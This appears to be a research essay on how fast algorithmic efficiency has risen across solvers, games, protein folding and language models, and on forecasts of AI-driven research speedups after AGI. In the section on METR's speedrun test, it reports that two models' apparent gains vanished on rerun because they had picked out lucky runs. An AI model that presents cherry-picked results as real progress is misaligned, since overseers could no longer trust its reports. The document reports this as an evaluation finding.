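Direct comparisons avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both are Transformers trained with about the same amount of compute, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growth in compute can explain why the newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers from how scores rise with compute in similar models that efficiency rose by a factor of two to five each year, which would be between 32 and about 3,000 times over five years.

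The comparison cannot separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. It may also leave out the compute of any larger model that generated some of the newer model's training text.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues made similar comparisons more systematically. They sorted models into ten overlapping bands of capability and, within each band, looked for models that needed less training compute than any earlier one. The compute needed fell by 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They trust this method less than their main one because each band contains so few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or 244 million times.

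## The records compared, and how typical they are

This table gathers the main records from the earlier sections. How long each record lasted matters, because a rate drawn from a single month, like the 244-million-fold one, is weak evidence about a whole year. "Measured" means somebody ran the old and new systems to about the same standard. "Inferred" means the figure also depends on a model, an estimate or a price.

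| Problem | Period | Algorithmic speedup | Yearly factor | Halving time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.7 | 1.4 years | Measured |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.1 | 6.3 years | Measured |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2007 | 68 | 1.3 | 2.6 years | Measured |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.2 | 3.5 years | Measured |
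| SAT | About 2000–2018 | About 20 | 1.2 | 4.2 years | Inferred from a tie |
| Chess, at the strength of a 1995 PC champion | 1995–2015 | 50 | 1.2 | 3.5 years | Inferred from slowed-down engines |
| Chess, at Deep Blue's strength | 1997–2016 | Up to 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.1 years | Inferred, with a rough count for Deep Blue |
| Chess, at the strength of a 2021 engine | 2013–2021 | 32 | 1.5 | 1.6 years | Measured |
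| Go, training | 2017–2019 | 50 | 7 or more | 4 months | Measured |
| Protein structure, use | 2021–2022 | 5 | 7 | 4 months | Measured |
| Protein structure, use | 2022–2025 | 6 | 1.7 | 15 months | Measured, partly on better-suited chips |
| Image recognition, training | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 | 15 months | Measured |
| Language models, training | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3 | 8 months | Inferred from a statistical model |
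| Language models, use | 2024–2025 | 6 | 3.3 | 7 months | Inferred from prices |

Among the records that cover at least seven years, the computing needed halved about every six years in the slowest case, linear programming after 2001, and about every eight months in the fastest, language models. Over a decade, the slow rate cuts the computing needed about threefold and the fast rate about 33,000-fold. Efficiency rose faster still for Go and protein structure, but only in the first two years or so after the first solution.

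No measured record in the table kept its halving time under a year for more than two years. The rates for language models are inferred. The closest thing to a direct test is Karpathy's cheap copy of GPT-2, which gives a halving time of about 13 months when hardware gains are excluded.

### How people picked these fields

Grace warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that improved most, and she applied this warning to her own data. Mixed-integer programming had attracted attention after its solvers sped up, and her physics simulations came from people who had picked them to show what software could do. She thought a biased sample could still show the high end of progress. To reduce the bias, she preferred problems that somebody had singled out before much progress had happened.

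Linear programming shows how much it matters when a field is chosen as an example. In 1987, when Bixby could not get funding for research on it, hardly anyone would have chosen it as an example of rapid progress. By 2010 the US president's science advisers were using it as one, and its fastest progress was already over. Part of the slowdown is probably real, but anyone who picks a field just after its fastest progress should expect slower progress in the following years.

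Chess may suffer from a different bias, which a reader raised as an objection to Christiano's proposed experiment. Fields with long, smooth histories are a selected sample, because a field in which one paper cut the required computation by 20 orders of magnitude would have no such history to study. Christiano agreed that board games have an obvious simple approach, so progress on them started early, and he put SAT and factoring in the same group. He thought chess was unusual mainly because its measure of performance had stayed the same, while image recognition kept moving to harder tasks.

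He knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems that anyone cared about, because researchers usually made such breakthroughs before the problem mattered.

### A sample from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson chose their 113 families of algorithms without looking at the rate of progress. They studied the problems covered in textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, using one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. About half of the families barely improved. The 14% that improved dramatically did so mostly because a later method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially.

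Between 30% and 43% of the families matched or beat hardware progress, depending on the size of the problem. Size matters because a better method usually saves more on a bigger problem, as with the search for a name in a list. These are their results, with the halving time worked out from the median rate:

| Items in the problem | Families that beat hardware | Median improvement per year | Halving time at the median |
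|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The slower half of the comparison table looks typical compared with these medians. SAT, mixed-integer programming and chess at the 1995 level had halving times of roughly three to four years. The neural network records all have much shorter halving times than the textbook median.

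The gains arrived unevenly, which the yearly rates don't show. An average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and some of those were enormous. For example, in 1977 the obvious method for finding the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum took about n³ steps. Researchers cut this to n² and then to n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold reduction in five years, so the computing needed halved about every six weeks. The number of steps then stopped falling, because any method has to look at every number at least once. This fits Christiano's remark about breakthroughs, since all these improvements came within five years of somebody posing the problem.

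Textbook writers probably favor problems with interesting algorithms, so sampling from textbooks would raise the measured rate. The scoring lowers it, because Sherry and Thompson considered only the worst case and gave no credit when a new method still took exponential time. Under that rule, decades of work on practical SAT solvers would not count as progress.

Researchers may have neglected some of the problems in the half that barely improved, which is unlikely to happen to AGI. Other problems in that half had no room left to improve. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites later work which found that about half of the problems already have exact algorithms with the best possible growth rate. The premise that a first solution is far from the most efficient one is therefore false for some textbook problems, where the first algorithm, or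 one soon after it, was already close to the limit.

### When an approximate answer will do

Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms, but accepting a small error can make a problem far easier. The usual example is the traveling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of stops. Finding the shortest route for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and it guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

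Li and colleagues, who include Thompson, looked for gains from approximate algorithms in 118 textbook problems. Only 28 had relevant approximate algorithms, and only about 20% of the 118 had gained significantly from them. At the sizes and error levels tested, 85% to 90% showed no noticeable speedup. Some of the rest improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because an approximate method avoided an exponential search. Very few problems fell in between, and allowing a larger error made little difference.

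As with ESMFold, a speedup that comes from accepting worse answers does not count as an algorithmic speedup. Still, the study matters for AI, because neural networks nearly always give approximate answers. Li and colleagues conclude that people should be skeptical that deep learning will find good approximations for every kind of problem. Their evidence concerns methods that guarantee a limit on their error, though, and a neural network can be useful without such a guarantee.

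### A better exponent can be a slower program

Theorists usually compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with problem size, ignoring constant factors. If an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n^1.5, the new method has the better exponent but is slower until n reaches a million. Theorists call this size the crossover point.

Factoring a number means splitting it into its prime factors. The number field sieve is slower at this than the older quadratic sieve for numbers below roughly 100 digits, but faster for longer ones because its running time grows more slowly with length. People have already factored numbers beyond that crossover point. Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose 10,000-fold. She could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

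Digits are an awkward unit for this comparison because the work grows much faster than the number of digits. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, going from 120 digits to 230 takes about 600,000 times as much work. After accounting for better hardware, a factor of about 60 would remain, which would come from better methods and bigger budgets. That factor is approximate because the formula is rough at these sizes.

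In October 2026 an Anthropic model produced a new algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had trimmed this only slightly. Many computer scientists assumed that the exponent could not fall below 2, and used this to argue that dozens of other problems were also hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a simpler and stronger version of the algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps.

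If the constants were equal, the new method would save less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers and would be twice as fast only for a list of 2^1,250 numbers. But the constants are far from equal, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical".

The proof also improved the exponents for many related problems, including finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Theorists had already shown how to convert these problems into one another, mostly to argue that all of them were hard.

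### Sixty years of the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 programs have used the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n steps for n samples. Many people suspected this was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI posted an algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε equal to 10^−13. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now". For a million samples, where log n is about 20, it saves less than a trillionth of the steps, even before counting constant factors.

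The saving in the exponent then grew quickly. In November, Yao and Liu (2026) proved a saving of about 0.003, which amounts to about 1% at a million samples, in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*. On November 24, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and that no method can do much better.

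That was an enormous step in theory, but Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that at a million samples even a perfect program could be only four or five times faster, ignoring constant factors. The theorem covers only additions and multiplications, not the time spent moving data through memory, which takes up much of a real program's running time.

Improving the constant can save more work than improving the exponent. In *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, Alman and Rao had earlier lowered the number of operations from the classic method's 5n log n to 3.75n log n, a quarter less work at any large size. If the constants were equal, the 0.003 reduction in the exponent would save that much only for a signal whose length has about 10^41 digits.

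Multiplying large whole numbers is a similar case. The previous best method took n log n steps, which was "widely believed to be optimal" (Harvey 2026, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*). OpenAI's method is faster by a factor of log n raised to a tiny power. Harvey, who helped invent the previous method, considers this a huge theoretical improvement despite the small power.

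### The worst case of SAT

Most computer scientists also believed until recently that the worst SAT problems would always take exponential time. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each produced an algorithm that disproved this. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps. The number of steps the new algorithms take is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, roughly C × n × log log n / √(log n), where C is a constant.

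Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated when OpenAI's formula beats trying every combination. If C is 2, the problem needs more than 10^32 variables. If C is 3, it needs about 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They then traced the constants through the proof for problems with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found no guaranteed speedup on any problem anyone could write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

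Anthropic's version has the same problem. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) tightened the analysis and cut the estimated crossover point, the number of variables at which the algorithm overtakes the best older methods, from about 2^(2.2 trillion) to 2^(8.6 billion). He also argued that no algorithm with the same grid structure could beat those methods below about 2^6,000 variables. Ordinary solvers, which have no guarantee of subexponential running time, handle industrial problems with millions of variables.

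Inflated constants like these were unusual in the textbook sample. In the 65% of families whose exact step counts Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct, the constants had not generally grown as the methods improved. The main exception they mention is fast matrix multiplication, whose record-setting methods nobody seems to have implemented. Forecasts of AGI's running cost should therefore be based on programs that people have run, and a new exponent should count only if the new method becomes faster at problem sizes that can be reached in practice.

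But the autumn's results also mean that decades without improvement are weak evidence of a limit. If solutions to a textbook problem have barely improved and nobody has proved a lower bound, better ones may just have been too hard for the people who worked on it to find.

### How close each field came to a limit

A lower bound is a proof that no method can use fewer than a certain number of steps. For example, a million names can be in 1,000,000! possible orders, and each comparison between two names can at best rule out half of those that remain. Any sorting method based on comparisons therefore needs at least about 18.5 million of them in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method from the 1940s, needs about 19 million, so progress stopped because later methods could reduce the number by less than 3%.

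The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps, and many researchers hoped to bring the exponent down to 2. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that the best possible exponent is 9/4. No further gains in the exponent are possible in theory, but the programs people use are still nowhere near 9/4.

Nobody has shown that any field in the comparison table is near its limit. A linear programming solver must at least read the problem, which takes seconds for zib03, but solving it took 16.5 hours on a large machine. Progress on linear programs still slowed after 2004, so something other than a limit must have caused the slowdown, perhaps a shortage of easy ideas or of customers who needed more speed. The limit people had assumed for SAT turned out to be wrong. Theorists have no useful lower bound on the computing needed to reach a given rating or accuracy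 in chess, Go, protein structure or neural networks in general.

One part of a system can reach its limit long before the whole does. DCFold uses one diffusion step where AlphaFold 3 uses 200. The number of steps can't go below one, so further savings must come from reducing the compute used by that step or by the rest of the network. Similarly, when a mixed-integer solver finishes a problem without branching, its search tree can't shrink any further, and only the work before the search can be made faster.

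## How fast efficiency could rise after AGI

People did nearly all the research behind past efficiency gains. After AGI, AI systems could do it, and each gain would let the same chips run more of these systems. Efficiency could therefore rise faster than in the past if the amount of research grows much more quickly than it used to, but it could rise more slowly if the first AGI has less waste to remove than the first solutions to earlier problems had.

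### Will the first AGI be wasteful?

The argument that the first AGI will be wasteful is based on a pattern that Hernandez and Brown described, in which a new ability takes a great deal of computing at first and becomes more efficient later. For example, engineers had already made language models more efficient before OpenAI's o3, but o3's best run on the ARC-AGI puzzles was still very wasteful. GPT-2 also had predecessors, yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in July 2026 that by some measures, training a similar model had since become about 700 times more efficient.

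The gains may also last longer than expected. By January 2025, contestants in the speedrun to train a small GPT-2 had already cut the time about fifteenfold. METR found that each record since then still cut it by a similar percentage on average, and that each 1% took roughly 16 hours of work. At that rate, one person working full time could double the speed in about seven months. METR had expected each 1% to take more work as the contest went on. But its figures come from interviews with two contestants and an AI model's guesses about the rest, and the commenter's curve for the same contest implies that each record gains less than the one before.

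The opposite view is that the first AGI will come after a long period of optimization has used up the easy gains, because AI systems that fall short of AGI will do a growing share of the research. Forethought gives the example of a system that speeds up software progress 30-fold. The systems just before it may already have sped up progress tenfold, and they would have found the easiest improvements first.

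Both views could be right, one about training compute and the other about inference compute. Better training methods carry over from one model to the next, so the first AGI would inherit most of them. Distillation and similar ways of reducing inference compute can only be applied once the model exists. That suggests a large early drop in inference compute even if training has become hard to improve. AlphaFold 2 followed this pattern, and its inference compute fell eightfold about a year after it won CASP14.

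### Is general intelligence too different?

Solver developers work on problems that are already precisely defined. Progress towards general intelligence may depend more on a few new ideas about how to set up the problem. If so, the solver records are weak evidence of how AGI would improve.

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* raised a similar objection. Past problems range from ones where nearly all the progress came from software to ones where nearly all of it came from hardware. The commenter argued that a measurement from chess, which was chosen because progress there is easy to measure, is probably useless unless there is a reason to think AGI is close to chess in this respect.

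Christiano disagreed. He was comfortable predicting that the kind of AI that helps with research is more like chess, SAT solving, factoring and image classification than like multiplication, where programmers had made little progress. The commenter had also called chess programming a slow accumulation of little tricks, and Christiano replied that machine learning is too. He added that someone who learns facts about many fields will usually predict a new field better than someone who dismisses each field as different.

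Christiano mainly argued, though, that similar returns to research across unrelated fields are evidence about neural networks too. Economists and AI forecasters have since estimated these returns for several fields, so his argument can now be compared with their estimates.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so a field that has used 1,000 researcher-years doubles its cumulative effort by using another 1,000.

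To see why r matters, suppose a company has done 1,000 researcher-years of work on efficiency, and its chips can now run AGI systems that do the work of 1,000 researchers. The number of chips stays fixed and no people take part in the research. After a year, the systems have doubled the cumulative research to 2,000 researcher-years, so the next doubling will take 2,000 more.

- **If r is 2**, efficiency has doubled twice, so the same chips do the work of 4,000 researchers. The next doubling takes them half a year and the one after that three months.
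- **If r is 1**, the chips do the work of 2,000 researchers. The next doubling takes another year, and so does every later one.
- **If r is 0.5**, efficiency has risen only 1.41 times. The next doubling takes 1.4 years, and the ones after that take 2 years and 2.8 years.

Each doubling of research needs twice as much work as the last, and the number of researchers grows by a factor of 2^r in the meantime. So each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how long the same company would need for a thousandfold gain in efficiency, if it upgrades its AI researchers once per doubling of research:

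| r | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 years |
| 0.83 | 25 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 5 years |
| 2 | 2 years |

A constant r above 1 would make efficiency infinite in a finite time, which is impossible, so r must fall below 1 before a system reaches its limits. The example also assumes that twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time and that they never wait for experiments. Without those assumptions, progress would be slower at every value of r.

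### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and research effort rises 2.36-fold, r is ln 2.5 / ln 2.36, or about 1.07.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates and adds a new one:

| Estimate | Subject | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
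| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, 2025 | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Forethought also cites 1.1 for linear programming. It lists 1.6 and 3.5 for two other kinds of solver, but it assigned those two numbers differently in an earlier paper, so neither is much use.

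Chess shows that fast progress does not imply a high r. The computing Stockfish needed to play at a given level halved every 1.6 years between 2013 and 2021, which is fast compared with the past records. But r was still below 1, which means that research effort on chess programs grew even faster.

The estimates lend Christiano some support. Halving times in the long records vary about ninefold, from eight months to six years, while the central estimates of r in the table vary only a little more than twofold. Accounting for research effort seems to remove much of the difference between fields. But the estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down.

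The measure of research effort is the weak point, as it was for Grace. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading laboratories since late 2022, about 2.36-fold a year. According to the same paper, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow only about 23% a year. Using that figure, the same gain in efficiency would give an r of about 4.4. Counting experimental computing as part of the effort would instead lower r to about 0.8.

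None of these is clearly the right measure. A laboratory benefits from ideas that other people publish, so its own staff numbers overstate how fast the relevant effort has grown. The whole sector includes many people who don't work on making AI systems more efficient, so its growth probably understates how fast that effort has grown.

### How Forethought reached 1.2

Forethought's estimate starts from a measurement and then goes through five adjustments:

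1. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers.
2. More efficient training also lets a developer train a more capable system with the same chips. Forethought doubled r for this, to 2.8.
3. Post-training and other improvements to finished models raised it to about 4.
4. In the scenario, computing for experiments stops growing, which lowered it to about 3.
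5. Some past gains came from methods that work only on bigger hardware. OpenAI's measurement at a fixed accuracy found a halving time of 16 months, against Epoch AI's 9, so Forethought multiplied r by 9/16, which gives 1.7.
6. AI systems will have used up some easy gains before they fully automate research, which took off another 0.5.

The result is close to the starting point because the large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Most of these are judgments, and the range of 0.4 to 3.6 is just the result divided and multiplied by three.

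The doubling in the second step also counts the value of a smarter system, which is not an algorithmic speedup. Forethought left that step out of its separate estimate for the efficiency of running a system. It started again at 1.4 and lowered this to about 1, because a method that makes a model smaller can save more in training than in use. It then raised the estimate to between 1 and 2 to allow for savings from techniques such as distillation, sending easy tasks to smaller models, and storing numbers less precisely. That range is the right one for the cost of matching the first AGI.

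### Efficiency and capability

A simple model of returns treats research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so too little output on one limits research as a whole.

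Efficiency without capability runs into the tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited computing can raise research output to at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. Here σ measures how easily effort on one task makes up for a shortage on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. An AI that could do half the tasks would therefore raise output at most sixfold, and one that could do 90% of them about 370-fold, however cheap it was to run.

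Without gains in efficiency, the supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 10,000 more, its total research can't exceed that of 11,000 people, even if AI can do nearly every task. Teaching the AI new tasks only divides the same chips among more tasks.

Each of the two kinds of progress has its own returns. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines its pace.

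For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four measured rates, giving half the weight to the study of language model prices and a sixth to each of the others. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, which gives the r of 1.07. One of the four rates, from the 2025 experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, is only 9% a year and leaves out every gain that grows with model size, including the switch to the Transformer. Dropping it would raise r to about 1.26.

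Tadepalli measures capability using METR's metric, the length of the longest task that an AI system completes in half its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Since 2023 the length AI systems can handle has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Longer tasks make up less of the work, so each doubling automates about 60% of what remains. This gives returns of 3.45, well above 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% depends on how common long tasks are, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

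Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs picked at random from plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, so AI progress kept accelerating with no new chips. Counted separately, 56% of the simulations had efficiency returns above 1 and 85% had capability returns above 1. Tadepalli says the 49% figure is not a probability. One reason to agree is that an estimate centered just above 1 with a wide range will put roughly half the simulations on each side of 1, whatever the true value is.

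The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter most. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency rates, but it accelerated in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The measurement problems with language models are therefore the main reason nobody can say whether the loop would sustain itself.

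The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, and including it would slow the projected progress. In the model, AI also never takes over the last human tasks, and an AI that is better than the best human researchers counts only as a more efficient one. Removing those two limits could make the projected progress faster.

### How fast could it go?

Progress could be fast even if r is near 1. Forethought considers a system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought expects this 900-fold increase in research labor to speed up software progress 2 to 32 times, with a middle guess of 8.

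Part of the evidence is a formula in which 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times faster and 30 times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. Extra researchers help less than extra speed because they duplicate some of each other's work. Both gains are far below 30 times because faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of 10, 21 and 28 times. Forethought's estimate was lower than all of these, partly because weaker AI systems would already have taken some of the easy gains.

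In Forethought's model, each doubling of software multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p measures how much extra research labor speeds up the work. Forethought sets p at 0.3, so if r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. At the middle estimates, nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial jump in labor, and the feedback loop mostly just keeps the pace from falling. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limit, so if r starts at 1.2, it would drop below 1 a sixth of the way there.

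Forethought assumes that the training compute needed for a fixed capability has recently been halving every six months. If that progress became eight times faster, the compute would halve about every 23 days. After a year at that pace, it would have halved 16 times, a reduction of about 65,000-fold, compared with fourfold at the old pace. No past record comes close to this, and the fiftyfold gain in training Go programs took nearly two years.

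Forethought's simulations gave about a 60% chance that software alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth. A year's worth means a year of progress at the recent pace, including progress from growth in computing. In a version of the model where AI help builds up over five years before full automation, the chance of ten years' worth was 32%. That seems to contradict the worry about easy gains running out, but this version starts from an earlier point, with a higher r and more room for improvement, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

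These figures assume that nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks.

### Experiments and training time

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed in these scenarios. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* considers it very unlikely that stronger models could raise the pace of AI progress from 2 times to 100 times within a few years, given the time needed to train them. It also argues that language models show no sign of going far beyond human ability as AlphaGo did. The new algorithms that AI systems found for 3SUM and other famous problems in autumn 2026 weaken the comparison with AlphaGo. They don't weaken the argument about experiments, because they were proofs that could be checked without long training runs.

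Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put a number on the shortage. They treat research as the product of computing and labor:

research = computing^(2/3) × labor^(1/3)

With this formula, doubling labor while computing stays fixed raises research output by only 26%. Returns therefore fall to about a third of their usual value, which puts every estimate in the table below 1. The highest, 1.89 for language models, would become about 0.6.

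Forethought made a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. It argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown as fast as the supply of chips, so laboratories can't run more such experiments now than before. Software has kept improving anyway, so adding researchers must have helped even without more experiments of that size.

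Tadepalli cites two estimates, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, of how easily research labor can replace computing. Labor and computing replace each other easily if all research computing is counted, but not at all if only experiments at the scale of the largest models are counted. If large experiments are the ones that matter, extra AI researchers would soon lack the computing to test their ideas, and progress could continue at a steady pace.

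The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast AI 2027 guessed that with a tenth of the computing, their progress would slow by only 40%. If they are right, limited computing would slow progress less than Ho and Whitfill's formula implies. A laboratory could test the guess by giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets, one of the experiments Ho and Whitfill propose.

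Training time seems to be a smaller problem. If research moves eight times as fast but each new model still takes months to train, finished models will lag behind the ideas. Developers can avoid this by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Forethought assumed that training runs must halve in length whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If software would otherwise have doubled five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, because one doubling goes to shortening training. The chance of three years' progress in one year was between 56% and 57% with or without this adjustment.

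### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies say that AI speeds up their own research, but they measure it in different ways. METR cites two self-reported estimates of how much more productive researchers became. The estimate in Anthropic's description of its model Claude Mythos Preview is about four times, and the one from a METR study is about two times. Both come with warnings not to rely on them. Anthropic also reported that its engineers added eight times as many lines of code to its software. More code could mean more research, but some of it could be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

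In July 2026, METR published a more direct test, again using the speedrun. It compared how much AI agents and people could improve the record for the same money. People needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and METR spent more than $10,000 testing them.

The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the models had been picking out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR judged about 70% of them good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

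METR summarizes each agent by the budget above which people are better value than the agent. That budget ranged from $0 to about $3,000, which was enough for a gain of a little over 1%.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because it tends to find the same kinds of improvement each time and run out of them. So AI could be cheaper than people for the first few improvements and still add little to the overall pace. METR concluded that agents working alone were not having a dramatic effect on progress in this contest.

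Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR says its setup probably wasted computing, which would make that share too high, but the result still fits the idea that experiments limit research more than labor does.

The test probably understates what AI contributes to a laboratory, because it leaves out people and AI working together, which is how most of the research now happens, and because stronger models have come out since July. But the speedrun is also unusually convenient for an agent, since a run takes less than two minutes and gives a single number. Some improvements to the largest models become clear only after millions of dollars of training. If agents struggled to beat people on the speedrun, they were probably further behind on finding improvements like these.

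### How far it could go

Forethought roughly estimates that AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. It assumes the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, so training a human expert over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, takes about 10^24 operations. It assumes that training the AI system takes 10^28. Both numbers are uncertain, and Forethought gives a range of 100 to a million times for the possible efficiency gain.

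If compute requirements kept halving every eight months, the historical rate for language models, a 10,000-fold reduction would take about nine years. At eight times Forethought's assumed pace, it would take ten months. The brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but AI laboratories' chips might not be able to run anything like its method.

Forethought expects another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, and arrives at this by multiplying guesses:

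| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Far more examples for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Time spent only on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| No need to fit inside a skull or use slow nerve signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning method | 3 to 30 |
| Copies that share thoughts directly | 3 to 10 |

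These add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowered the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The first row has the widest range and is the most doubtful. It takes a rule for balancing a Transformer's size against the amount of its training text and applies it to the brain, which may follow a different rule.

These larger figures describe how much more capable a system could get with the same training compute, not how far the compute needed to match the first AGI could fall. Forethought thinks there is much less room to reduce compute while ability stays fixed. For example, nobody could train an AGI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce one word. The 10,000-fold gap with the brain is the better guide to how far compute could fall, because a person learns to do the same work with that much less.

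The gap also concerns training only. Forethought assumes that the system, once running, matches a human expert per unit of computing, so the comparison leaves no gap in running it. If the first AGI instead needed 100 times the brain's computing to do one person's work, the brain would show that a 100-fold reduction in the computing needed to run it was possible. If it needed less than the brain does, the comparison wouldn't show how much further that computing could fall.

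## Consequences for deployment and oversight

Once we know how far a cost has to fall, we can use its halving time to work out when it will get there. For example, if the first AGI cost $1,000 per hour of skilled work and a person cost $100, the AGI's cost would have to fall tenfold to match the person's. That takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings, so the wait would be about 3.3 times the halving time.

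This table gives the wait at three past rates. The last column shows the wait if research runs eight times faster, which is Forethought's middle guess for what happens when AGI replaces human researchers.

| Past rate | Halving time | Wait until the AGI costs $100 an hour | Wait if research is eight times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models, 2024–2025 | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3 months |
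| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | 7 months |
| Chess at the strength of a 1995 PC champion | 3.5 years | 12 years | 18 months |

The starting price affects the wait less than one might expect. If the first AGI cost $10,000 an hour, its price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $100 an hour, which would take only twice as long as a tenfold fall at the same rate.

These waits reflect only better algorithms, but chips get cheaper too. If the cost of computing kept falling by 30% a year, as it did in the study of language model prices, the waits in the third column would shrink to about 1.5, 2.7 and 4.2 years, with the largest reductions where algorithms improve most slowly.

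### Copies on a fixed stock of chips

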